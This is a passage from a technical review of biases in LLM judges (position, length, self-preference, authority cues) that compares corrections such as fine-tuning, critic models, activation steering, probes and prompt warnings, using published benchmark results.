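The judge in the last row improved a lot, but it may have learned to treat the added features as a sign of a bad answer, which would be a mistake when a good answer has them. It did 5 points better on the biased pairs, where the added feature nearly always favours the worse answer, than on the original pairs. A judge that ignored these features would do about the same on both. The biased pairs might also be easier because the researchers filtered out unclear ones, but the other judges all did worse on them.

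Raising the share of bias-specific pairs from one for every four ordinary pairs to equal numbers of each lowered the judge's agreement with the labels on RMB, a general test of judges, from 60.7% to 53.2%. It also made the judge slightly less resistant to bias.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) trains Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages on records in JudgeLM's format. The first stage teaches the judge to follow explicit grading criteria. The second uses direct preference optimisation on pairs of verdicts, where the preferred verdict stays the same when order, length or formatting changes and the rejected one shows a bias. The third uses GRPO to make the judge's scores for single answers agree with its choices between two.

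Agreement on a set of human-labelled pairs rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and was 75.7% without the second stage, which targets bias. Consistency rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, but this measures whether scores match choices, so it doesn't show how much position bias remained. The consistency reward is also indirect because, unlike the stricter reward in J1, it compares each output with reference scores and never compares two of the judge's own verdicts.

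### A separate model that checks the verdict

People who use a commercial judge through an online service can't use most of these methods. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, leave the judge unchanged and train a second model to criticise its verdicts. Their Reasoning-based Bias Detector reads the prompt and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and labels the verdict as biased or not. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and decides again, until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

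They built training data for four biases:

| Bias | Change to the material |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | The correct solution to a maths problem becomes a bare final answer, while the wrong one keeps its working |
| Position | The two answers swap places |
| Bandwagon | A sentence claims that 90% of people prefer the worse answer |
| Sentiment | The correct option gets a gloomy tone and the others a cheerful one |

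A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right before the change and wrong after it. A larger reasoning model explained why each verdict was or was not biased, and Yang, Bao and colleagues kept the explanations that reached the right label. About 1,670 of these were enough to fine-tune detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The 8B detector raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and from 54.4% to 61.0% for GPT-4o. On the other biases, it raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 points. That average is high largely because of verbosity, where the gain was 37.2 points, compared with 9.9 for bandwagon and 8.5 for sentiment. The detector is given only one order at a time, so it can't check whether the verdict changes and has to infer from the content that something is wrong.

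The verbosity result needs some caution. With the detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct bare answer 92% of the time, up from 20%. But it was right on both the original and the altered version of only 44% of the problems, so it was right on at most 52% of the originals. The detector therefore did more than correct errors caused by length. It may have solved the problems itself, since it is a reasoning model, or learned that the short answer in such pairs is the right one. Yang, Bao and colleagues saw a tendency to favor the short answer in a version trained only on labels, and found that training on explanations worked better. The full detector also helped on factual questions, raising Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on verbosity pairs from 71.2% to 79.6%, although the detector's verbosity training was all on mathematics.

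The explanations also improve the judge's accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on the verbosity pairs rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the label "biased", and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis. Each check takes 6.6 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent.

With the detector, Llama-3.1-70B did about as well on position bias as Skywork-Llama-3.1-70B, a judge fine-tuned from the same model. Llama-3.1-70B was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs without the detector and 61.4% with it, while the fine-tuned judge scored 60.6%.

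### What training costs

Retraining a judge requires access to its weights and a supply of good verdicts. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4. A judge trained on such verdicts also picks up the preferences of the model that supplied them. Swapping the answers does not correct a preference for long answers, because the longer answer keeps its higher score in the swapped copy.

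Training a judge to imitate a larger teacher model can also make it less consistent. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on verdicts and explanations from Llama-3.1-70B, its consistency on JudgeBench fell from 68.9% to 62.9%, even though "A" and "B" were the correct answer equally often in the training data.

Trained judges can also do badly outside the conditions they were trained for. The consistency of a JudgeLM judge trained without reference answers fell from 73.5% to 67.8% when it received them. In Yang, Feng and colleagues' tests, JudgeLM-7B agreed with 47% of the labels on RewardBench, compared with 77% for Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model. In Yang, Bao and colleagues' bandwagon test, Prometheus 2, another specialised judge, almost always followed the false claim about majority opinion and was right only 1.4% of the time.

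The linked-order training in J4R caused a similar but smaller loss. It used only reasoning problems, and CompassJudger-7B's accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, which started as a weaker judge, improved from 72.4% to 76.5% on the same test. A developer whose judge already works well therefore risks more by retraining it, and should test the retrained judge on ordinary chat answers as well as on swapped pairs.

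## What happens when a judge's internal activations are edited?

Editing a judge's activations, unlike fine-tuning, leaves its weights unchanged, so a developer can vary the strength of an edit or switch it off. Experiments so far have used open-weight judges, most of them small. Some edits remove a bias almost completely, but they often change correct verdicts too.

### How a steering vector works

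A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into probabilities for the next token.

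These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Since every layer works by adding to the residual stream, an experimenter can add something as well:

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activations.

A common way to find v is to take a judge's average activations on prompts where it does not show a bias and subtract the average on prompts where it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that each list of activations has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) with the bias and (1, 3) without it. Then v is (−1, 2), which points from the biased average to the unbiased one. Adding half of v to a stream of (2, 1) gives (1.5, 2), midway between the two averages.

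### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested activation editing on self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Llama then chose the better summary in each pair. The majority vote of three other models, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, served as the standard of quality. Barzdukas and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and discarded those where the order changed the verdict.

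They sorted the remaining verdicts into three groups. In an unjustified self-vote, Llama chose its own summary but the three models preferred GPT-3.5's. In a justified self-vote, Llama chose its own summary and the three models agreed that it was better. In a correct rival vote, Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary and the three models agreed that it was better.

One version of the prompt hid who had written each summary. The other labelled Llama's own summary and told Llama to consider its writing preferences, which may have encouraged the bias.

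They built steering vectors in two ways. The first, contrastive activation addition, subtracts one average from another:

v = mean activation in unbiased judgments − mean activation in biased judgments

The second learns the vector by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts v in small steps to reduce

−log P(desired verdict) − log(1 − P(biased verdict))

The first term falls as the steered model becomes more likely to choose the rival's summary, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to choose its own. Training took 20 steps and used the unjustified self-votes in which Llama was most confident.

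The table shows the share of verdicts that each method changed. A perfect correction would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

| Method | Unjustified self-votes | Justified self-votes | Correct rival votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference fine-tuning (DPO) | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Mean difference, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Learned vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
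| Mean difference, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Learned vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the unjustified self-votes (first column of figures), compared with 49% for fine-tuning and none for a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference. But the same vectors also changed many correct verdicts.

The row for the warning prompt probably mixes two measures. Read literally, it would mean the warning reversed every justified self-vote and no unjustified ones. The last two figures make more sense as the share of verdicts that stayed the same. In that case, the warning changed 12% of the correct rival votes and no self-votes.

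How much these side effects matter depends on how common each kind of verdict is. In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, 20 are unjustified self-votes, 50 are justified self-votes and 30 are correct rival votes, so 80 are correct. The mean-difference vector built without authorship labels corrects 19.4 of the 20 errors but keeps only 6.5 of the justified self-votes and 23.1 of the rival votes, so the number of correct verdicts falls to about 49. Fine-tuning corrects fewer errors but overturns far fewer correct verdicts, so the number rises to about 82.

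With a different mix, this vector would improve accuracy only if

0.97 × unjustified self-votes > 0.87 × justified self-votes + 0.23 × correct rival votes

A judge would have to be wrong about nearly half of its self-votes to meet this condition, even if it never voted for the rival.

In the assumed mix, the steered judge chooses the rival's summary 86 times out of 100, although that summary is better only 50 times. The vector may therefore encode "choose the other answer" rather than bias. Every biased judgment used to build it was a vote for Llama's own summary. If the unbiased judgments were mostly votes for the rival, subtracting the averages captured the difference between voting for itself and voting for the rival, as well as any difference in fairness. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that justified and unjustified self-preference may lie along different directions, or that a single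 direction cannot represent them. They also say the judge's order bias may have interfered with the mean-difference vectors.

Editing a model's activations with a steering vector can control its answers about authorship without making them more accurate. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model had to say whether it had written various summaries. The steering vector came from activations that varied with the model's uncertainty about the next token. At one setting, the model gave a probability of about 99% that it had written a summary, whether the actual author was the model or a person. At the opposite setting, it gave about 5% in both cases.

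The labels in *Breaking the Mirror* are also least reliable for the self-votes labeled unjustified, which are the votes the edits are meant to correct. Human raters agreed with the three-model majority on 85% of the justified self-votes and about 90% of the correct rival votes, but on only 44% of the self-votes labeled unjustified. In the rest of that last group, they sided with Llama, so many of the changes counted as corrections may have moved its vote away from the summary people preferred.

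Several of the same researchers later questioned whether such votes show self-preference at all. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced a judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, its mistake doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments, uncertainty on difficult comparisons accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A vector built from "biased" judgments may therefore partly encode how hard the two answers are to compare.

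### Attention that ignores the order of the answers

Changing how a model handles position can remove order effects without a steering vector. In an ordinary language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the activations for the second answer reflect the first answer, but not the other way round. The model also encodes each token's position, which makes attention depend on distance.

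Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, change both features without any training. Their method, PINE, works in three steps:

1. Tokens in each answer can attend to the other answer, while the words within an answer keep their normal order.
2. When the model processes an answer's tokens, PINE numbers the positions as if that answer came last.
3. For tokens after both answers, including the verdict, PINE calculates how much attention each answer would get if position did not count. It then places the answer with more attention closer.

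None of these steps uses the original order, and Wang and colleagues prove that the output is the same whichever answer comes first. In early tests, they added up the attention over all of an answer's tokens, but this replaced position bias with length bias, so PINE uses the average instead.

The edit was tested on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions. The "midpoint" is the average of the first two columns, which is roughly the accuracy a judge should have when the order is random.

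| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Midpoint | Reported for random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

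Wang and colleagues report reasoning gains of about 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But several random-order scores are well below the midpoint, which is hard to explain by chance. Measured against the midpoint, Llama-3-8B's gain almost disappears and Qwen1.5-72B gets worse by about 7 points. The other three judges still gain 3 to 7 points, so making a judge insensitive to order can improve its accuracy, but not reliably.

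PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary judgment, or roughly as long as judging the pair in both orders. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, PINE scored 73.4% on the reasoning questions and 66.7% on the whole of RewardBench, compared with 69.0% and 65.9% for combining the verdicts from both orders. PINE therefore offers little overall advantage over running this judge twice.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting position and prevents the options from attending to one another. Llama-3-8B scored only 61.7% on RewardBench when Wang and colleagues applied a similar block on attention without training. *Set-LLM* instead fine-tunes the model to adapt it to the new arrangement.

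With random option orders, Egressy and Stühmer's models matched or outperformed ordinary ones on multiple-choice questions. They did much better under a stricter test that counts a question as correct only if the model is right in every order tried. These questions are a stand-in for judging, so the result for real judges is uncertain. Egressy and Stühmer also had to remove option numbers, because a label such as "1" reintroduces the order. For the same reason, a judge built this way would become sensitive to the labels if it had to choose between "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

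### Removing a direction or switching off heads

A steering vector adds the same amount to every item. Projection removes an amount that depends on the item. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which edits reward models, uses this formula for a single bias:

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

The direction p has length 1 and comes from the difference between two average activations, as before. The product p · h is the component of the item's activations, h, along p. When α is 1, the edit removes that component. For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the product is 3 and the edited activations are (3.2, −2.4), which have no component along p. If p represents answer length, projection can remove more from the activations for an answer that is much too long than from those for an answer only slightly longer than its rival.

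In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 open-weight judges. Removing the length direction changed measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests a slight overcorrection. Agreement with human labels did not change. A developer could therefore remove most of a judge's measured length bias without making its verdicts more accurate.

Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads that contributed most to position bias. This reduced the difference between the two orders by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. They had to test the heads by editing them because a common shortcut, which estimates each component's direct contribution to the output, agreed poorly with the effects of removing components (a correlation of 0.31).

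Even a clear ranking of attention heads can reflect something other than the intended bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a method that finds "social bias" heads by comparing responses labelled fair and unfair. The resulting ranking correlated strongly with one based only on response length (−0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B). In Qwen, nine of the top ten social bias heads were also among the ten most strongly associated with length. Within a single prompt, however, those heads did not track length, so the association came from differences between the groups of responses.

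*Inside the Unfair Judge* used stronger controls for judges that score single answers. It added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. Adding the matching bias direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score similarly, and subtracting the direction from those for an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

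Editing along the direction for a different bias had less effect than using that bias's own direction but more than using a random one, so the biases overlap inside the model. Each bias also occupied about three to five directions at one late layer, so editing with a single vector leaves part of the bias in place.

The paper presents steering as a causal test, not a correction method. It subtracted the vectors only in cases where a cue had already lowered the score by at least 2 points, and in normal use a developer would not know which scores had fallen. A detector based on the same directions might help. On three benchmarks not used in its training, it ranked an unfairly lowered score as more suspicious than a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read the text. Applying the edit only to suspicious cases could limit the damage to correct verdicts, although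 the detector would still misrank about one pair in five.

Edits to reward models have also had mixed results. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that suppressing activations directly is harmful to performance because the same activations encode both style and quality. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into a larger set of more specific features, and suppresses the features linked to style. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer, and preserved overall performance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) edits individual neurons. It improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks, but reduced it on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

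Larger edits can damage abilities unrelated to judging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) identified components that five models used both for giving a rating and for choosing a label such as "Yes". Switching them off destroyed the models' ability to judge. In Gemma-3-12B, it also reduced accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 79% to 18%, while switching off the same number of random components reduced it to 56%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the shared components reduced accuracy on the same questions from 78% to 48%, a smaller drop than switching off random ones caused.

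The effect of an edit also varies within one model family. Feldhus and colleagues copied activations from a prompt that led to a top rating into a prompt that should have led to "No". On RewardBench, this changed the verdict to "Yes" on every pair for Qwen2.5-7B but on only 41% for Qwen2.5-14B. A developer can't assume that an edit tested on a small judge will work on a larger model in the same family.

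### Choosing a different edit for each item

A fixed vector pushes a judge in the same direction whether its verdict is right or wrong. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, calculate a new edit for every item:

h′ = h + α · V · a(x)

V contains a small number of directions, and a(x) gives the amount of each to add for item x. A small trained component calculates these amounts from the judge's activations and its original rating probabilities. The judge's weights stay fixed.

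The training data are individual human ratings, and the aim is to reproduce their spread, including disagreements, rather than to remove a specific bias. Lyu and colleagues measure the distance between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives averages over 14 sets of ratings with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge.

| Method | Distance from human ratings |
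|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 |
| Best correction of output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 |

Correcting the output probabilities alone achieved nearly 90% of the improvement. Editing the activations still beat the output corrections on 13 of the 14 sets, and it trained about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning. On the 11 sets with ordered ratings, the judge's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579.

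When Lyu and colleagues calculated an edit from each test item's own human ratings, the distance fell to 0.179. So a suitable edit usually exists, but it is hard to find for an item that nobody has rated. The trained method needs ratings for each criterion, transfers poorly to other tasks, and can make accurate predictions worse.

### Reading a verdict from the activations

Developers can also leave the activations unchanged and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the better answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared probes with the verdicts of 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on human labels reached 84.6%.

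Length explains part of this gap. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and formatting, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was better that the verdicts did not reflect, but about half of the probes' advantage over guessing depended on surface features.

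The benefit was much smaller on ordinary comparisons. On MT-Bench, probes reached 75.6%, against 69.7% for verdicts averaged over both orders. On JudgeBench, the figures were 54.8% and 54.5%, and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, the probes did slightly worse than the verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probes helped most where length alone predicted the human label well. They suggest using a probe when a classifier based only on length is right at least 75% of the time, and rechecking this threshold on new tasks.

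Fine-tuning may make better use of the same labels than a probe does. In one comparison with equal numbers of labels, a lighter form of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while a probe raised it to 63.4%. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the opposite with 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge. A probe raised the judge's accuracy from 70.0% to 75.3%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 65.9%, but they did not adjust the fine-tuning settings for the task.

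For judges that score one answer at a time, the evidence on probes conflicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage from probes on two sets of human ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), however, a probe on Qwen3-14B had an average correlation of 0.48 with reference scores, compared with 0.29 for the average rating weighted by the judge's output probabilities. Mukherjee and Sitaram think probes can help with single scores when these probabilities are unreliable. Using a better judge may be simpler, since the same weighted average from Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.60 without a probe.

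Some probes need no human labels. Feldhus and colleagues read a rating from a single direction they had found by editing activations. On small sets of preference data, this rating did better than the judge's stated rating in four of the five models. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, the probability-weighted rating did better than the one read from the direction. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes on small models to predict the scores of a larger one. Judging this way takes less compute, but the probe can inherit the larger model's biases.

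## How do these tools compare with telling the judge to beware of bias?

Unlike most corrections, a warning needs only a few sentences in the prompt. In recent tests, warnings reduced the bias from fake citations a lot but position bias only a little. Strongly worded warnings also led some judges to call clearly unequal answers a tie.

### Four conditions, three judges, seven biases

The broadest test comes from Capital One, an American bank. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B, under four conditions.

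The standard prompt asks for the correct answer without an explanation, and it already tells the judge to be objective and avoid any potential bias. The warning also names and describes one bias. The warning about authority, for example, tells the judge that citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. In the third condition, self-critique, the judge gives a verdict under the standard prompt, analyzes in writing whether the named bias affected it, then decides again. The fourth condition is the same, except that the analysis comes from the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, the external critic that Yang, Bao and colleagues trained on four biases.

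Those four biases are position, length, claims about majority opinion, and emotional tone. Yin and colleagues reused the existing tests for them and built new tests for authority, confidence and formatting, with 500 items for each bias. For the new tests, Llama-3.3-70B made the wrong answer look better and the right answer look worse. In the authority test, the wrong answer cites invented research, such as a 2021 paper supposedly showing that phones die if charged past 100%. The right answer in that example is that nothing in particular happens. In the confidence test, the wrong answer is worded confidently and the right one tentatively. In the formatting test, the wrong solution to a maths problem has typeset equations and headings, while the right one is in plain text.

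The position column below gives swap consistency, and the others give accuracy, all in percent.

| Judge | Condition | Position | Length | Majority | Tone | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 87.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| | Warning | 85.6 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| | Self-critique | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
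| | External critic | 82.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 80.0 | 95.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| | Warning | 83.9 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| | Self-critique | 78.2 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| | External critic | 76.2 | 97.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Standard | 83.7 | 76.4 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
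| | Warning | 86.4 | 75.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| | Self-critique | 87.8 | 91.6 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| | External critic | 60.4 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

The warning had its largest effect on authority bias, where it raised accuracy by 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss and by 24 for Gemma. Claude made 106 errors on this test under the standard prompt, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. The totals imply that the warning also turned three correct verdicts into errors.

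Self-critique did worse than the warning here because the judge often saw that a citation was fake but justified its verdict another way. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, but still defended the answer that cited it because that answer addressed the question more directly.

In every authority pair, the answer with citations is the wrong one, so a judge that always picked the answer without citations after the warning would get a perfect score. Yin and colleagues did not test pairs in which the correct answer has citations, so part of the gain may be overcorrection.

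For position bias, the warning raised consistency by 4 points for gpt-oss and 3 for Gemma, but lowered it by 2 for Claude. Between 14% and 16% of verdicts still changed with the order of the answers. These effects are close to the noise in the experiment, since Yin and colleagues report Claude's consistency after self-critique as 91.8% in one comparison and 92.6% in another. The warning also describes position bias only as favouring the first answer, and includes an instruction for judges that lean that way to reconsider the second. This could make the bias worse in judges that lean towards the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on news summaries. A fitted position term can be positive or negative, so subtracting it works for a lean in either direction.

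Accuracy or consistency rose with warnings in only 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, although Yin and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. It fell in seven, including formatting for all three judges, but never by more than 2 points.

Self-critique improved every combination except gpt-oss on position, 20 of 21 in all. The largest gain was for Gemma on length, from 76.4% to 91.6%. Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than attention to bias, since the standard prompt forbids an explanation and self-critique requires a written analysis. No condition tested a prompt to think again that didn't mention bias.

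Naming the bias helped Claude with length but not with position. When Claude was asked only about "any systematic bias", its consistency on position was as good as with the specific critique (93.2%), but its accuracy on length was 94.8%, hardly better than with no critique. Telling Claude that the verdict came from another model changed the results by at most 0.8 points, so the judges did not seem to favor their own verdicts.

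The external critic did worse than no correction in five of the nine combinations involving new biases. It also lowered consistency on position for all three judges, although it was trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The critic reviews only one order of the answers at a time, so it may overturn a verdict in one order but not in the other. It did help all three judges on length, majority claims and tone.

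A warning adds no calls to the judge, while self-critique adds two, one for the analysis and one for the new verdict.

### Rubrics, reasoning and swapping

A developer can also change how the judge works without mentioning bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared a minimal prompt with several such remedies. With the rubric, the judge gives scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, the judge must analyze the answers before giving a verdict. The combined method adds swapping and the tie rule to both. The table shows percent agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar.

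| Judge | MT-Bench, minimal | Rubric | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar, minimal | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
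| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Counting order swapping on its own as one remedy, Soumik tested four remedies on five judges, which makes 20 comparisons on each benchmark. At the usual 5% level, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

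Three gains on MT-Bench remained statistically significant: the combined method for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5 points), and step-by-step reasoning for Claude (7.3 points). The gain from reasoning is significant in a regression that allows for some pairs being harder than others, but not in McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one method got right and the other got wrong. Reasoning corrected 62 of Claude's verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong. The combined method corrected 69 and made 23 wrong, and its gain is significant in both tests.

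On LLMBar, only one gain survived: Claude's 13 points from step-by-step reasoning. Four losses also survived, all with methods that create ties, which LLMBar counts as errors. Three came from swapping alone, for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, and the fourth was Llama's 13-point drop with the combined method. No result from rubrics alone survived on either benchmark.

Claude's gains on MT-Bench came with a large drop in ties. Under the minimal prompt, it called 24% of pairs a tie, the same share as in the human labels. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 4%, yet agreement rose, so many of the original ties were probably on the wrong pairs even though the overall share was right.

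Asking the judge to reason step by step also weakened the preference for Markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro. The same prompt strengthened some judges' preference for length. GPT-4o's score on padded answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The combined method raised both scores further, to +0.28 and +0.14. These figures come from only 50 pairs, but they are a reason to check for other biases after correcting one.

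Gemini Flash with the combined method was the cheapest good option, at about a tenth of a cent per pair. Claude with the same method cost about 15 times as much and agreed with people slightly less often.

Soumik recommends either making the formatting of answers uniform or telling judges to ignore it, but did not test a warning. The warning did not help in Yin and colleagues' formatting test, but their judges were right at least 91% of the time without it, so they had little room to improve.

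### Warnings that turn real differences into ties

A judge told to ignore a cue may become less likely to choose either answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* measured this with answers that display citations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged pairs of answers built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article.

The first test compared two answers with the same content, one of which repeated its evidence in a block of citations. When asked simply for the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 86% of the time, Claude 51% and DeepSeek 47%. Length did not explain the preference, because when the experimenters added empty text instead, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the shorter answer more than 99% of the time and DeepSeek 92%. Under the strictest instructions, all three judges called every pair with identical content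 a tie.

The second test used 100 pairs with a real difference. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain one gave the full chain of evidence and the one with citations left out a step. In one pair, for example, both answers said that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain answer explained how the people named in the evidence were connected to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators working separately both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs.

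The judges saw these pairs under five sets of instructions:

1. Choose the better answer overall.
2. Do the same, but don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced.
3. Ignore citations, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
4. Judge correctness first. If both answers are correct, use the completeness of the support to decide, but never the presentation.
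5. Prefer an answer only if it is more correct. If both are correct, choose a tie, even if one has better support.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which each judge chose the better-supported answer. The test also included two open-weight judges. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore presentation | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
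| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

The collapse in the last column is mostly because the strict instructions require a tie on these pairs. The column before it is more worrying. Those instructions tell the judge to use the completeness of the support, yet Claude still called 28.5% of the comparisons a tie and Gemma 57%. Human annotators also called a tie on only about 12% of the pairs that Claude tied under these instructions, and on 15% of those that DeepSeek tied.

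Without a warning, the judges almost never chose the weaker answer on these pairs, so the citations were not misleading them and a warning could only do harm. A warning was useful on a third set of pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific and people mostly chose a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse answer with citations 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%.

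The mild warning reduced all three figures to zero. On the pairs with a real difference, no judge lost more than 3 percentage points with it. Stronger wording therefore had no added benefit on either set and led to many fewer correct verdicts. It is less clear whether the mild warning would also be enough for answers with identical content, because the published results for those pairs cover only the plain and strict instructions.

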